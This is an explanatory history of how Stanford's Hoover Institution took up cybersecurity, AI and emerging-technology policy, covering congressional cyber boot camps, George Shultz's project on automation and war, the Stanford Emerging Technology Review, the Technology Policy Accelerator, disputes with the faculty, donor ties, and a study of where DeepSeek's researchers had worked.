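# How the Hoover Institution came to work on technology policy and AI

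## The institution and its first cyber and technology programs, before 2020

The Hoover Institution on War, Revolution and Peace is a think tank at Stanford University in California. It became known for its work on economics, foreign policy and the history of the twentieth century. It took up cybersecurity and artificial intelligence later, mostly after 2010. Lawyers who had been studying terrorism turned to cyberwar, a political scientist began training congressional staff, and George Shultz, a former secretary of state then in his late nineties, gathered experts to discuss how AI would affect jobs and armies.

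### An archive that became a think tank

Herbert Hoover, a Stanford graduate and later US president, started the institution in 1919 as an archive of First World War documents. His first gift of $50,000 paid for scholars to search for records in Europe, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Hoover Institution*, and the collection soon grew to cover the Russian Revolution and the Soviet Union. After his presidency he clashed with an increasingly liberal Stanford faculty. In 1959 he took control of the institution away from the professors but kept it within the university.

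Hoover's director still answers to Stanford's president rather than to a dean, and nearly all the money comes from endowment and donations. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Plan 2018* (2018) put the endowment at nearly half a billion dollars. Persis Drell, then Stanford's provost, said in Stanford Magazine's *A Hoover Handbook* (2021) that she helped pay for the library, because it is open to the whole university, but did not fund Hoover itself. A board of well over a hundred supporters oversees Hoover's strategy, finances and independence from the rest of Stanford. The Hoover Institution's *Overseers* currently lists prominent Silicon Valley investors such as Mary Meeker and Douglas Leone among the members.

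Hoover calls its scholars fellows. Senior fellows hold the highest rank, and peers, the director and Stanford's president have a say in appointing them. About two-thirds also hold tenure in a Stanford school or department, as Stanford Magazine reported, while roughly a fifth come from outside the usual academic categories, often from government or the military. This mixture shaped the technology work because Hoover could put a retired admiral and a law professor on the same project and share people with other Stanford centers.

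Herbert Hoover's 1959 statement to Stanford's trustees remains the institution's official mission. He wrote that the federal government should take "no governmental, social or economic action" unless local government or the people could not act for themselves. He also wrote that the institution should use its records against the making of war and must not be "a mere library." The statement does not mention technology. The 2018 strategic plan states the mission more briefly as "economic prosperity, national security, and democratic governance." It treats cybersecurity as one of several national security subjects, alongside alliances and nuclear proliferation, and does not mention AI. The Hoover Institution's current *Mission Statement* lists the effects of "rapid technological innovation on governments and economies" as one of five focus areas.

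### From the law of terrorism to the law of cyberwar

The legal work began with the Koret-Taube Task Force on National Security and Law, a group of mostly outside professors led by Peter Berkowitz, a Hoover senior fellow. It held its inaugural dinner on a January 10, probably in 2008. Hoover gave no year in its account, but it listed Matthew Waxman as a Columbia law professor, a post he took up in 2007. In remarks that did not mention computers, Berkowitz told the guests that criminal law and the laws of war both seemed to apply to terrorism but neither fit it completely, because the new enemy belonged to no state and wore no uniform. He wanted the group to work out which laws would fit, and how Congress, the president and the courts should divide the job.

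Four years later, the task force had a different agenda. At its meeting on January 5, 2012, Waxman and Kenneth Anderson spoke on the law and ethics of robot soldiers, Gabriella Blum of Harvard discussed miniature and invisible weapons, and Jeremy Rabkin of George Mason University talked about taking the offensive against cyber threats (Hoover Institution 2012). The move into cyber threats was fairly natural for this group, because a hacker, like a terrorist, may act for no state or hide a state's role in the attack, and so falls into the same gap between criminal law and the law of war.

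The task force also published two series of online essays. In *Future Challenges*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, took a skeptical view of cybersecurity treaties, and Amy Zegart examined why Congress oversees the intelligence agencies so weakly. In *Emerging Threats*, Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin wrote about rethinking the law of armed conflict to meet cyber threats, and the journalist Shane Harris wrote about drones that fly without human control. Neither series is dated, but Blum's and Jeremy Rabkin's essays in the second cover much the same subjects as their January 2012 presentations, which places that series at about that time.

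A successor group, the Jean Perkins Foundation Working Group on National Security, Technology, and Law, added technology to its title and had Goldsmith as chair. The Hoover Institution says the group's subjects include cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, and both the need for state surveillance and its dangers. The foundation and James J. Carroll III, a Hoover overseer, funded it. The group replaced the earlier one sometime between the 2012 meeting and the winter of 2016–17. By that winter, Goldsmith and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution were interviewing authors for the Hoover Institution's podcast *Security by the Book*, which lists them as the group's cochairs. The Hoover Institution's summary of one episode, on the legal case for drone strikes, refers to powers that President Trump "will inherit."

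The group published much of its work through *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law. *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, by its founders Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021), dates its launch to September 2010. Two of the three had belonged to the Hoover task force from the start, so Hoover was first linked to *Lawfare* through them. The working group also issued longer studies as the Aegis Series. Harvard Law School's list of Goldsmith's writings includes one from April 2021, on whether the US military's policy of "defend forward," which means disrupting hackers before they reach American networks, respects other countries' sovereignty. This program, unlike Shultz's, continued past 2020.

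### Three days of cybersecurity for congressional staff

Zegart, a Hoover senior fellow, was also codirector of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). She built the cyber program across both institutions with Herbert Lin, a physicist by training and chief scientist of the computer science board at the National Academies in Washington. They organized the first Congressional Cyber Boot Camp, which Hoover and CISAC co-sponsored on August 18–20, 2014. About two dozen senior Senate and House staffers from both parties attended. Some worked for the intelligence, judiciary and homeland security committees, and others for individual members such as Nancy Pelosi and John McCain.

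According to the Hoover Institution's schedule, the staffers heard a lunch address on Monday by Jane Holl Lute, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, and then had classes on security as a concept, on threats and on offensive operations. That evening, they had to handle a simulated cyber crisis, playing officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, along with people from private companies.

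Tuesday's sessions covered the technical principles, the economics and psychology of security, and the law. At dinner the staffers heard Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, in conversation with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Rice was then a Hoover senior fellow and became the institution's director six years later. On Wednesday a panel from Microsoft, Palantir, Visa and other firms described how companies fight cybercrime. Facebook's security chief, Joe Sullivan, spoke at lunch, and the group spent the afternoon at Google.

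The legal task force supplied several of the teachers. Waxman taught in the session on law, and Paul Rosenzweig, who had written for *Emerging Threats*, in the one on economics and psychology. Matteo Martemucci, an Air Force officer who had attended the 2012 meeting as a visiting Hoover fellow, taught offensive operations. Wittes debated Jennifer Granick of Stanford Law School on civil liberties, a year after Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency. Wittes called it "lazy" to assume that every security measure costs liberty. Granick replied that people in Silicon Valley did not trust the government to police the internet without hacking it in secret. When the staffers met Google's security chiefs, they discussed the wide gap between the government and technology companies over privacy, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional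 staffers to Silicon Valley*. (The institute is CISAC's parent organization at Stanford.)

Zegart also wanted to bring computer scientists and social scientists together, set up a standing council of officials, scholars and executives, and expand teaching for students and policymakers. In their welcome letter, which the Hoover Institution (2014) quoted, she and Lin argued that experts agreed on the importance of cyberspace but disagreed about most other things, including strategy, doctrine and even what data to use. They thought this left room for Stanford to lead.

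Lin moved to Stanford in January 2015 as CISAC's first senior research scholar for cyber policy and security, and also became a Hoover research fellow. "When I was recruited, Stanford told me to think big," he said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Herb Lin*. Part of his job was to connect cyber research with law, medicine, business and engineering across campus. He also hoped to found a policy journal, design undergraduate courses, and start unofficial talks with other countries, modeled on CISAC's nuclear dialogues with China and Russia. He helped with the White House cybersecurity summit that brought President Obama to Stanford that February.

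In November 2014, shortly before Lin arrived, Stanford announced a university-wide Cyber Initiative with a $15 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation. The foundation's president, Larry Kramer, and Stanford's president, John Hennessy, had both spoken at the boot camp three months earlier. The grant went to Stanford rather than to Hoover, but the initiative co-sponsored the 2015 and 2017 camps, so some Hewlett money may have supported events in Hoover's buildings.

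Thirty staffers came in August 2015. Zegart led the simulation herself and changed its premise so that the staffers played employees of a technology company after a major breach. They were split into departments such as legal and engineering, and executives from Intel, Uber and Palo Alto Networks questioned them as the board. Anyone who writes rules on disclosing breaches would learn something from playing that role. Kevin Mandia of the security firm FireEye told the group that governments were behind 29 of the 30 significant attacks his company was then investigating, according to Stanford News' *Cybersecurity boot camp draws congressional staffers to Stanford*. Rice returned to give a keynote with Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, and the staffers visited Facebook.

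Hoover ran a version of its congressional camp for journalists in 2016. The third congressional camp, in August 2017, drew almost three dozen staffers and had a waiting list. The fictitious company under attack was called Frizzle. The listed speakers included the investor Marc Andreessen and Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, and the program ended with a trip to Tesla's factory.

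In an October 2015 talk, Zegart said the camp had "already paid dividends in legislation on Capitol Hill," according to the Hoover Institution's summary, *Decoding Cyber Threats*, which names no law. Two years later, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*, the organizers said that one of McCain's lawyers had attended a camp and that McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, afterwards visited and consulted CISAC and Hoover. They also said that former participants regularly called Lin about pending legislation. Lin credited the camp with leading to his seat on President Obama's commission on cybersecurity, which issued its recommendations in December 2016.

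These are examples of access, and they come from the people who ran the program. The conversations were confidential, so outsiders cannot trace any legislation to them. Lin's years at the National Academies would have made him a plausible commissioner anyway. The warmest praise from a participant came from Jamil Jaffer, a Republican Senate counsel, who said the 2014 camp brought together people who would not otherwise talk, but he was a visiting fellow at Hoover from 2016 to 2019, according to the Federalist Society.

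Lin himself saw the difficulty. He and the Stanford computer scientist John Mitchell ran a project, under a National Science Foundation award, to produce short videos and other cybersecurity lessons for policymakers. Their poster about the project, *Cybersecurity Education for Policy Makers*, describes the students as busy people who must learn in hours, can dismiss the teacher, and will not take tests before and after a course. (The poster has a 2012 heading but mentions the boot camps, so it is probably from 2014 or later.) In practice, the teaching is considered successful if the policymaker says it was. Mitchell and Lin called this "a terrible way to ascertain success or effectiveness!" but had no better method to propose. By that standard, the boot camps were popular and useful for making contacts, but their effect on legislation is unproven.

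### Shultz on jobs and weapons

Hoover began serious work on AI through Shultz, who had also been secretary of labor and of the treasury. He worked with James Timbie, a physicist who had advised the State Department for more than three decades, much of that time on arms control. A 2017 conference at Hoover led to *Beyond Disruption*, a book they edited with the journalist Jim Hoagland and published in June 2018. Its subjects range from gene editing to the American presidency, but the opening chapters are about automation and war.

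*Technological Change and the Workplace* (Timbie 2018) argues that earlier waves of mechanization and offshoring took manual and routine work, and that software that learns from data can take over cognitive work too, including medical diagnosis, legal discovery and writing software. Timbie cites an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of workers are in occupations with a high probability of automation. That figure describes exposure and is not a forecast of unemployment. Timbie declines to predict whether jobs will grow or shrink overall, noting that people who have studied the question are closely divided.

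He is more confident about the remedy. Displaced workers could move into the half of the economy that automation would spare in the near term, into new occupations, or into the 6.2 million American jobs that were open in June 2017. The obstacle is getting them into those jobs. He argues that community colleges do this well and cheaply when they design courses with local employers. A typical two-year program in California costs $2,000 to $3,000. Better job counselors might help more than anything else. He would also extend Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that supports workers in full-time training for up to two years, to people who lose jobs to automation. He rejects a guaranteed basic income, arguing that work also gives people self-respect and a place in the community.

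The plan depends on some work remaining that machines do not soon learn to do. One of Timbie's examples to show that people will keep a role is chess. He wrote that a human with a computer could at the time beat any computer playing alone. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little, so the example is now evidence against his claim. If AI learns the new occupations as fast as people can retrain for them, cheap courses and good counselors will not be enough.

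T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, wrote the chapter on war, *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). He argues that AI, cheap drones and 3D printing together favor "small, smart, and cheap" weapons over the few expensive ships and aircraft on which American forces rely. These weapons would give small states and armed groups reach that only major powers used to have. He also expects defenders to benefit more than attackers, because an army on the move is easier to find than one that stays hidden.

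That fall, Shultz began a longer project on these themes, Governance in an Emerging New World. The Hoover Institution (2018) announced that he and Timbie planned to hold meetings about every three weeks through the 2018–19 academic year, beginning with Russia and China. In their opening letter to the winter 2019 volume, *Emerging Technology and America's National Security* (Shultz, Cunningham and colleagues), Shultz and Timbie sharpened the argument about jobs by comparing AI to the mechanization of farming. When machines replaced farm workers in the twentieth century, schools had time to prepare the farmers' children for other work. AI moves faster, they wrote, so the displaced workers themselves will need a fresh start.

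The volume's three papers dealt with Russia and NATO, with insurgents and terrorists, and with China. In their closing observations for the Hoover Institution, Shultz and James Ellis, a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command, called China's military build-up and its pursuit of AI the most pressing concern. They judged that the United States and its rivals could all get the new technologies, and that the important thing was putting them to practical military use. They wanted faster Pentagon purchasing, immigration rules that keep talented people in the country, and closer ties between the military, universities and industry. From Stanford, they wrote, the gap between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon looked "increasingly like a chasm." They also cautioned that speed may win battles, but in strategy it can make a crisis less stable.

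The project closed in August 2020, according to the Hoover Institution. Shultz and Timbie's summary volume, *A Hinge of History*, came out that November. They compared the moment to the end of the Second World War and argued that the United States was, as the Hoover Institution (2020) put it, "remarkably well positioned" if it acted with care. Their proposals again included retraining and better schools, and now also covered migration, the social safety net and national security. Shultz turned 100 that December and died the following February.

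## How the technology work was reorganized under Condoleezza Rice

Condoleezza Rice became Hoover's director on September 1, 2020, just after Shultz's project ended. Stanford had announced in January that she would succeed Thomas Gilligan, who led Hoover for five years. She had joined the university in 1981 and was its provost from 1993 to 1999, according to Stanford News' *Condoleezza Rice to lead Stanford's Hoover Institution*. In a statement to The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, she listed the hard questions facing the country, including opportunity, the environment and America's role abroad, and said that "the impact of technology weaves through all of these concerns."

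Technology was not yet central to Rice's plans. On the day she took office, the Hoover Institution described her vision in terms of data-driven research, free markets and democracy. A year later, her opening letter in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) dealt mainly with the pandemic, schools, China and state government. In between, she had to defend Hoover against part of Stanford's faculty.

### The dispute with the faculty

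The dispute at Stanford over Hoover began with Scott Atlas, a radiologist and Hoover senior fellow who advised President Trump on COVID-19. In 2020, 98 Stanford physicians and researchers criticized his statements on the pandemic in a public letter, and he threatened to sue them. That September, more than 100 professors signed a petition asking whether the commitment to private enterprise and limited government in Hoover's mission statement gave it a "predetermined point of view" incompatible with open research. In November, the Faculty Senate, which represents Stanford's professors, condemned Atlas's actions.

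Rice answered the petition at a Faculty Senate meeting in January 2021, according to Stanford News' *Stanford's relationship to the Hoover Institution highlights Faculty Senate discussion*. She agreed that Hoover "has a view" but said the same of other Stanford centers, such as the Clayman Institute, which works for gender equity. She said Hoover's values did not dictate what its fellows found, and she presented figures showing that the fellows gave equally to both political parties. The comparison with other centers is fair, but the donations are weaker evidence, because scholars can support either party and still work for an institution that expects certain answers. A better test would be how often fellows publish findings that go against Hoover's mission statement, but Stanford News reported no such count from either side.

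On February 11, four professors asked the Senate to create a committee to review Hoover's relationship with the university. Stephen Monismith, an environmental engineer, called Hoover a "partisan think tank," according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate votes to put University Provost, Hoover Director in charge* (2021). He contrasted it with Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which says it has no ideological commitments. The article also noted that Richard Epstein, a legal scholar at Hoover, had predicted in March 2020 that the coronavirus would kill at most about 5,000 Americans; it had killed almost 500,000 by the time of the meeting. Branislav Jakovljević, a colleague of the four professors, had argued a day earlier in The Stanford Daily's *On the Hoover Presentation in the Faculty Senate* (2021) that the committee should be independent because Hoover tolerated "inflammatory and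 unscientific public statements" by its senior fellows.

Persis Drell, the provost, opposed the idea. She said academic freedom meant the university did not judge its scholars' opinions, and that judging only one side of politics would be especially wrong. John Etchemendy, a former provost, then proposed that Drell and Rice instead report together on "increasing interaction" between Hoover and the rest of Stanford. Three-quarters of the senators backed the amended resolution, according to Stanford News' *Faculty Senate seeks future report on increased collaboration*. David Spiegel, one of the four, said it sounded like "Leave us alone. We'll take care of it." He had a point, since the professors had asked for an outside look at Hoover and the Senate gave the job to Hoover's director and a provost who had just spoken against the committee.

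Drell and Rice reported back in February 2022. About 70 senators and Hoover fellows had discussed academic freedom and campus debate over three dinners. Rice said she wanted more joint appointments with the rest of Stanford. The only technology item in the Stanford News article *Faculty Senate details increased interaction with Hoover Institution, grading changes* is a planned Hoover Science Fellows Program for scientists and engineers whose work has policy implications.

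The technology program did bring Hoover closer to the rest of the university, but there is little sign that it began as a response to the Senate. Rice had already listed technology among Hoover's research priorities in her January 2021 presentation, and a Hoover project on China had held a four-day conference on AI and surveillance in September and October 2020. The speakers included Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), who later became a main contributor to Hoover's technology report. When Rice and her colleagues explain how that report began, they talk about visiting politicians, not the Senate. The Senate's request may have made it easier for Rice to ask the engineering school for help, but that is a guess. The program also did not address the original complaint, which was that fellows were making claims about a pandemic when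 they lacked the relevant expertise.

### A working group and a yearly symposium

The first new body was the Technology, Economics, and Governance Working Group, which Hoover launched in spring 2021. Its leaders were Amy Zegart, who had built the earlier cyber program, and John Taylor, an economist who had chaired the search committee that chose Rice. According to its statement of purpose, the group would study what drives innovation, what risks new technologies bring, and how to govern them. Its subjects included competition with China, privacy, disinformation and the duties of corporations. At its first public session that April, Taylor talked about companies leaving California for Texas, where taxes are lower. John Chambers, the former head of Cisco, argued for policies that help startups, and David Goldfein, a retired Air Force chief of staff, said he could not modernize the service without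 Silicon Valley.

The group promised "objective analysis" leading to policy recommendations. Yet in the Hoover Institution's launch announcement, Taylor and Zegart already warned that heavy-handed regulation of big technology firms could hurt innovation, and called for market-based policies. This was close to what the petitioners had complained about. In the group's defense, researchers usually start with some idea of what they will find, and Hoover published the group's working papers as their authors' views, not its own.

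Alongside the working group, Hoover ran Tech Track II, a yearly symposium for defense officials, technology executives and academics. The name comes from "track two" diplomacy, in which people outside government, often former officials, discuss matters that serving officials would find hard to raise. Rice, a Soviet specialist, said in 2025 that the two sides in such talks mostly "didn't speak the same language," and that Washington and Silicon Valley sometimes had the same problem. Rice did not start the series. A January 2024 summary in Hoover's *News & Press* describes the fifth annual symposium, so the first probably took place in about 2019.

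At the November 2022 symposium, General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then the Air Force's chief of staff, said about 80 percent of the research driving key technologies took place outside the Defense Department. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser and one of the hosts, said the department was still too slow to innovate, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022). Two other hosts, Raj Shah and Michael Brown, were Hoover visiting fellows who also worked as technology investors. They knew the subject well, but investors in the field stand to gain if the Pentagon buys more from startups.

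### The origins of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review

Rice announced the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR) at the reception for that symposium on November 30, 2022. In this yearly report, Stanford scientists would explain ten fields of technology to policymakers. The Hoover Institution traced the idea to the 2021 symposium, but Rice and Zegart have since usually traced it to a visit by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. Hoover gathered scientists from across the campus to brief him, and at the end he asked how he was supposed to keep up. Both accounts could be true, since the symposium could have shown the need for the report and Warner's visit could have suggested its form.

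The organizers also learned from the visits that many of Stanford's leading scientists and engineers had never met each other, the cochairs wrote in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Foreword* (2023), and that "we did not know what we knew." Rice brought professors together at a series of lunches and then at a dinner at her house, according to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023). She needed the professors because Hoover had few scientists of its own. She said Hoover's fellows knew how to get ideas to policymakers but could not tell policymakers what was happening in nanotechnology.

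Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, became a cochair with Rice, Taylor and Zegart. HAI joined as the third partner. Herbert Lin, who had started the cyber boot camps with Zegart, became director and editor in chief. The 157-page first report came out in November 2023. The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023) reported that 75 faculty members contributed. By 2025 Hoover counted more than 100 scholars in 40 departments and institutes.

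### How the report is made

According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the organizers chose fields for its first edition from government, industry and think tank lists of key technologies, and also consulted scientists at Stanford and elsewhere. They wanted fields in which Stanford was strong. They limited the list to ten fields as a matter of discipline, so it is not a ranking of the world's most important technologies.

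A tenured professor leads the work on each field and gives a seminar on it to colleagues from other fields. Fei-Fei Li took AI, for example, and the bioengineer Drew Endy took synthetic biology. Postdoctoral scholars and students do much of the groundwork. For the 2023 edition, 18 postdocs and 11 undergraduates interviewed faculty from 30 departments and drafted background material. Lin and managing editor Martin Giles, who spent 25 years at The Economist, run the editing from Hoover. According to a Hoover Institution mailing, Rice has said that the scientists explain the technology and Hoover's experts explain its implications.

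The 2022 plan made the professors who lead the fields responsible for collecting comments on the accuracy of the drafts. An advisory board of executives, academics and former officials advises on issues and trends. Neither the plan nor the forewords describe formal peer review by scientists outside Stanford. That is normal for a primer, but it means each chapter depends heavily on the judgment of one professor and the people around them. The cochairs call SETR "a view from Stanford, not *the* view from Stanford," and warn that colleagues might give a different account of the same field.

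SETR makes no specific policy recommendations. In the foreword to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, Rice, Widom and Zegart explain that Washington already has plenty of reports whose recommendations were forgotten or overtaken by events. They want a reference work that successive officials can use, and describe its mission as "informing, not advocating." Avoiding recommendations probably also makes it easier for senators from both parties to appear at the launches.

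Even so, the report contains strong opinions. Stanford University's 2026 summary says the United States is "still not executing well" on biotechnology and needs "swift and ambitious actions." It also warns that planned cuts at NASA could weaken the country's long-term position in space. The foreword mainly argues for more federal money for basic research. The cochairs note that federal research and development spending fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016, and that companies will not make up the difference because their investors want returns sooner. They add that if present trends continue, China will spend more than the United States on basic research by the end of the decade.

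The economic argument is sound, since a company has little reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals can also use. The projection about China is weaker because it only extends the rate of change between 2012 and 2024. As a research university, Stanford also has much to gain from such funding, so this part of the report comes from an interested party.

### Three editions and their launches

The organizers did not publish in 2024 because they wanted to wait until the new administration took office in early 2025. Eight of the ten fields have stayed the same throughout, though some have been renamed.

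| Edition | Main change in the ten fields | Washington launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First list, with a chapter on nuclear technologies | January 25–26, 2024, including an event with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo |
| 2025 | Lasers replaced nuclear technologies | February 25, 2025, in a Senate office building, with Senators Todd Young and John Hickenlooper |
| 2026 | Quantum technologies replaced lasers | January 28, 2026, in the US Capitol, with Senators Chris Coons and Dave McCormick |

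The cochairs moved quantum computing out of the semiconductor chapter and into a new chapter that also covers quantum sensing and communications, because interest in the subject had grown. They moved lasers into the discussion of themes that cut across fields, reasoning that lasers mostly serve other technologies. The 2026 edition has fifteen such themes, including "frontier bias," the mistake of assuming that only the newest technologies can change the world. Taylor, who cochaired the first two editions, did not cochair the third.

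After the 2025 launch, the contributors briefed members of Congress, the White House, the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to the Hoover Institution. They also ran boot camps on AI, biotechnology and emerging technology for congressional staff before the 2026 edition came out. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the project, had warned at the start that a yearly report would not be enough for policymakers to keep up.

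Hoover and Stanford have described all these briefings but have not given figures for readers or downloads, or named a law or decision that SETR changed, so its effect is as hard to measure as that of the boot camps. Widom gave the nearest thing to a measurement at the 2026 launch, when she said that about a third of the questions she got in Washington two years earlier had been about AI, and that "now it seems to be 95% AI," as the Hoover Institution reported. This was an impression rather than a count, but if it is roughly right, officials want the AI chapter far more than the other nine. Widom urged the audience to read about biotechnology.

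### The Technology Policy Accelerator

On June 16, 2025, Hoover formally launched the Technology Policy Accelerator (TPA), with Zegart as director and Giles as her deputy. Hoover was already using the name, and the TPA's first newsletter was about the 2025 edition of SETR. Much of the work that became part of the TPA was also older, including SETR and Tech Track II. The web page of the 2021 working group now lists the TPA's material, so the TPA seems to have absorbed that group.

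The Hoover Institution listed three other projects. Bio-Strategies and Leadership encourages policymakers to treat biology as a strategic subject. The Project for Accelerating Defense Tech Innovation connects startups with the Defense Department. Leadership for Responsible Space Policy studies how to govern space as it becomes more crowded and commercial. Work on robotics and open-source intelligence was to follow. Zegart also planned a series of "contrarian" papers on where most experts might be wrong, and a project to collect evidence on what university research does for the country.

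Investors, executives, lawyers and diplomats came to the launch party, and Zegart told them she hoped to hold one every quarter. According to the Hoover Institution's transcript, she said that if Hoover feeds people well and brings them together, "good things are going to happen. That's the theory of change." She was half joking, as she was when she said her "secret metric" was that the TPA's corridor now had as many physicists as political scientists. The second remark is decent evidence that Hoover had changed the kind of people it worked with, but it isn't evidence about whether policy has improved.

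### Money and outside ties

Hoover named no donors and gave no budget when it launched the TPA. The largest gift it has announced for the program came in 2026, when the Hewlett Foundation, which had also funded Stanford's Cyber Initiative, gave $2.5 million. The money pays for a new Tech Futures Lab and supports Tech Track II. Zegart, who leads the lab with Lin, told the Hoover Institution that debates about technology risk too often rest on "fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture." Maria Langan-Riekhof, who once ran the CIA's Red Cell, a unit that challenged the agency's assumptions after the September 11 attacks, is helping them. She and her colleagues plan to run scenario exercises and war games with officials, scientists and investors to anticipate technological surprises.

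Other donors' names appear in job titles. Zegart is the Morris Arnold and Nona Jean Cox Senior Fellow, and Lin is the Hank J. Holland Fellow in Cyber Policy and Security. Hoover has also used SETR in its fundraising appeals.

The advisers to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR) include people with money in the fields it covers. The review lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Thomas Siebel, the founder of the AI software company C3.ai; Mary Meeker, a technology investor and Hoover overseer; and Peter Scher, a vice chairman of JPMorgan Chase. The bank's Washington offices hosted the event with Raimondo in 2024. Rice is a founding partner of the international consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, and another of its partners, the former defense secretary Robert Gates, is also on the advisory board. When Stanford announced Rice's appointment in 2020, it said she served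 on several boards but didn't name them.

The first campus launch, on November 14, 2023, showed the same closeness to industry. Widom told the audience that Stanford's faculty would give an "impartial explanation of the technology," because they follow their curiosity and do not need to make a profit. Rice then interviewed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen about his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," in which he attacks the idea of holding back a technology until its effects are known. He blamed regulation for the failure to build the thousand nuclear plants that President Nixon had wanted by 2000. According to the Hoover Institution, he also acknowledged that people can misuse technology. No critic of the manifesto appears in Hoover's account of the program.

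The Hoover Institution promises "independent scholarship, free from political pressure" in its fundraising. SETR has some protections, since tenured professors lead the chapters and do not depend on Hoover for their jobs. The advisers' published role is to advise, and there is no evidence that any adviser or donor has changed a chapter. But Widom's argument about profit is only partly convincing at a university whose faculty and former students founded Alphabet, Cisco and Nvidia, as the cochairs proudly note. Tenured professors can still have a financial interest in a company, and advisers can still influence which subjects get attention despite a ban on recommendations. Publishing the financial interests of contributors and advisers next to their biographies would be an easy way to let readers judge for themselves.

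## The scholars and their research on cyber, AI and other technologies

In December 2021, Rice told Stanford's trustees that Hoover was widening its hiring and might bring experts on AI or biotechnology into the social sciences, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Board of Trustees Hears Panels on Civil Discourse, Deliberative Democracy* (2021). Hoover has since hired a few people from outside, given titles to Stanford engineers and enlisted other professors for SETR. Political scientists have still done much of its AI research.

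### Engineers, newcomers and fellows who changed subject

The science fellowship that Rice planned in early 2022 existed by 2024, according to the Hoover Institution. By early 2025 the science fellows included three engineers who already taught at Stanford: Allison Okamura, who works on robotics, Simone D'Amico, on spacecraft, and Drew Endy, on synthetic biology. Mark Horowitz, a chip designer, advised on SETR as a member of its faculty council, but Hoover's newsletter did not give him a fellow's title.

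Endy is still an associate professor of bioengineering. Hoover Institution's *Drew Endy* lists him as a science fellow and a senior fellow by courtesy, an extra title for someone whose main job is elsewhere. USCC's *Drew Endy Bio* (2025), from the congressional commission on US-China relations, shows that he held both titles by February 2025. He leads Hoover's biotechnology project, is a core faculty member at CISAC, and directs the iGEM Foundation, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Drew Endy*. The foundation is named after a student genetic engineering competition that he helped launch.

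The newcomers from outside Stanford had more varied backgrounds. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who had taught at the Naval War College, studies cyber operations and runs Hoover's wargaming program. She is in the Hoover Fellows program, which Hoover set up in 2019 for early-career scholars. Fellows get five years for research, can renew once, and may become senior fellows after ten years, according to the Hoover Institution (2024). Steven Koonin, a physicist who was under secretary for science at the Energy Department under President Obama, is a senior fellow who works on energy and climate.

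Philip Zelikow, a historian who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, had worked in diplomacy and history rather than AI before he came to Hoover. He was a new senior fellow in April 2024, when he chaired a conference on AI safety that Hoover held with HAI. Officials from the new American and British AI safety institutes discussed how to test systems that keep changing.

Other fellows changed subjects while they were at Hoover. Zegart became known for studying intelligence agencies, and the Hoover Institution now lists emerging technologies among her specialties. She also chairs Stanford's steering committee on AI and international security. Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists who had studied Congress and elections, began testing chatbots. Lin's shift was smaller, since he had worked on defense policy and arms control for the House Armed Services Committee in the late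 1980s, according to Stanford University's *Herbert Lin*. With this mix of people, Hoover mostly applies social science methods, such as surveys and wargames, to AI systems that others have built.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers had worked

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Zegart and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford, looked at who had built the model. They traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five research papers using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications that links researchers to the institutions on their papers and so shows roughly where they worked and when.

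The database had affiliations for 201 of the authors. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 197 had been affiliated with one at some point. Forty-nine had once had an American affiliation, 31 of them for a single year, and most of the 49 ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train first-rate AI researchers at home. In their view, export controls and spending on computing will not be enough to keep the American lead, and the United States must compete harder for talent and improve its schools.

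The main finding is believable, but the records are poor evidence about individuals. They miss a degree taken abroad if the person published nothing there. A database like this can also merge people who share a name, which is a serious risk with Chinese names in Latin letters. The American institutions in the study include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel cell company and Zero to Three, a nonprofit that works on infants' development, all unlikely places to prepare for building language models. Zegart and Johnston also describe Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although by most accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China.

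Missing degrees would make the team look more Chinese-trained than it is, and merged names would make it look less so, so the total may not be far off. The claims about the 49 people with American experience are much weaker, because mix-ups with a few dozen namesakes could account for many of the 49.

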